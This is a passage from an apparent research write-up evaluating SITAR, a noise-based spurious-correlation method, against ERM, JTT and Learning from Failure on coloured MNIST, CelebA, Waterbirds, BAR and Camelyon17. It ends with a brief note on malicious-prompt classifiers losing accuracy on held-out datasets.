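3. It adds noise in proportion to that correlation, replacing z_j with z_j + α · v_j · e_j, where e_j is random and α sets the overall amount. The classifier has to predict the label correctly from the noisy numbers and give nearly the same output as it does without the noise.

The numbers most strongly correlated with the label get the most noise, so the classifier learns to depend on them less. In coloured MNIST, the number with the highest correlation, about 0.72, controlled the digit's colour.

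The table shows ERM's score and how many percentage points three methods gained over it. For the digits, colour matches the label 90% of the time in training, and this link is reversed at test. The scores for faces and Waterbirds are worst-group accuracies. BAR consists of photographs of actions linked to places, and the Camelyon17 test slides come from hospitals absent from training.

| Dataset | ERM | SITAR | JTT | Learning from Failure |
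|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 27.3% | +44.2 | +33.9 | +42.3 |
| Celebrity faces | 47.2% | +33.9 | +33.9 | +30.0 |
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | +14.7 | +14.1 | +5.4 |
| BAR | 60.5% | +11.2 | +8.0 | +2.4 |
| Camelyon17 | 81.6% | +1.6 | +0.2 | −0.9 |

All three methods gain least on the tissue slides, and their gains on the digits are the largest or tied for the largest. Since the methods work in quite different ways, the decline probably has more to do with the datasets than with SITAR.

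The decline is partly due to ERM leaving less room for improvement. On the digits, SITAR closes 93% of the gap between ERM and the 75% ceiling. If we take ERM's average accuracy as a rough ceiling for faces and Waterbirds, and its accuracy on familiar hospitals for Camelyon17, SITAR closes about 70% of the gap on faces, 60% on Waterbirds and 12% on Camelyon17. The datasets stay in the same order, but the differences between digits, faces and birds are much smaller.

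SITAR's lead over ERM on Camelyon17 is too uncertain to count as a gain, because it is smaller than SITAR's standard deviation of 2.1 points. ERM's score also differs between studies. Ye, Li and colleagues measured it at 94.7%, 13 points higher than the baseline used for SITAR. Pal and colleagues regard the hospital as a spurious cue linked to the label, whereas Ye, Li and colleagues found that diversity shift dominates this dataset. If the main problem is that new hospitals stain and scan their slides in unfamiliar ways, a method that suppresses a known link can't be expected to help much.

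Pal and colleagues also trained models on data with no bias-conflicting images. In this setting, SITAR gained 70.3 points on the digits, where ERM scored zero, but only 7.2 on Waterbirds. They suspect that a background is harder to isolate than a digit's colour because it spreads over the whole picture. On faces, SITAR gained 31.4 points when the label was hair colour and 45.7 when the label was attractiveness.

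SITAR's success on the digits also depends on the assumption that whatever correlates most strongly with the label is spurious. This holds in two-colour MNIST, where 25% label noise and a 90% colour link make colour correlate more strongly than shape. In natural images, the most predictive feature may well be the right one to use. Even on digits, when colour carries no information in training, the assumption lowers accuracy: SITAR scores 69.9% at test and ERM 73.8%. Training SITAR with 5% label noise would be a harder and more informative check before moving on to photographs.

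Removing the colour from a coloured digit leaves its shape intact, but natural cues may be harder to separate from the features a classifier needs. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) examines text classifiers that detect malicious prompts and tests them on whole datasets left out of training. One model's accuracy was 8.4 points lower than in ordinary tests. Seven standard remedies, tried on that model or a larger one, changed accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. The worst result came from removing the directions in the model's internal features that identify the source dataset, apparently because the same directions also help to detect malicious prompts.
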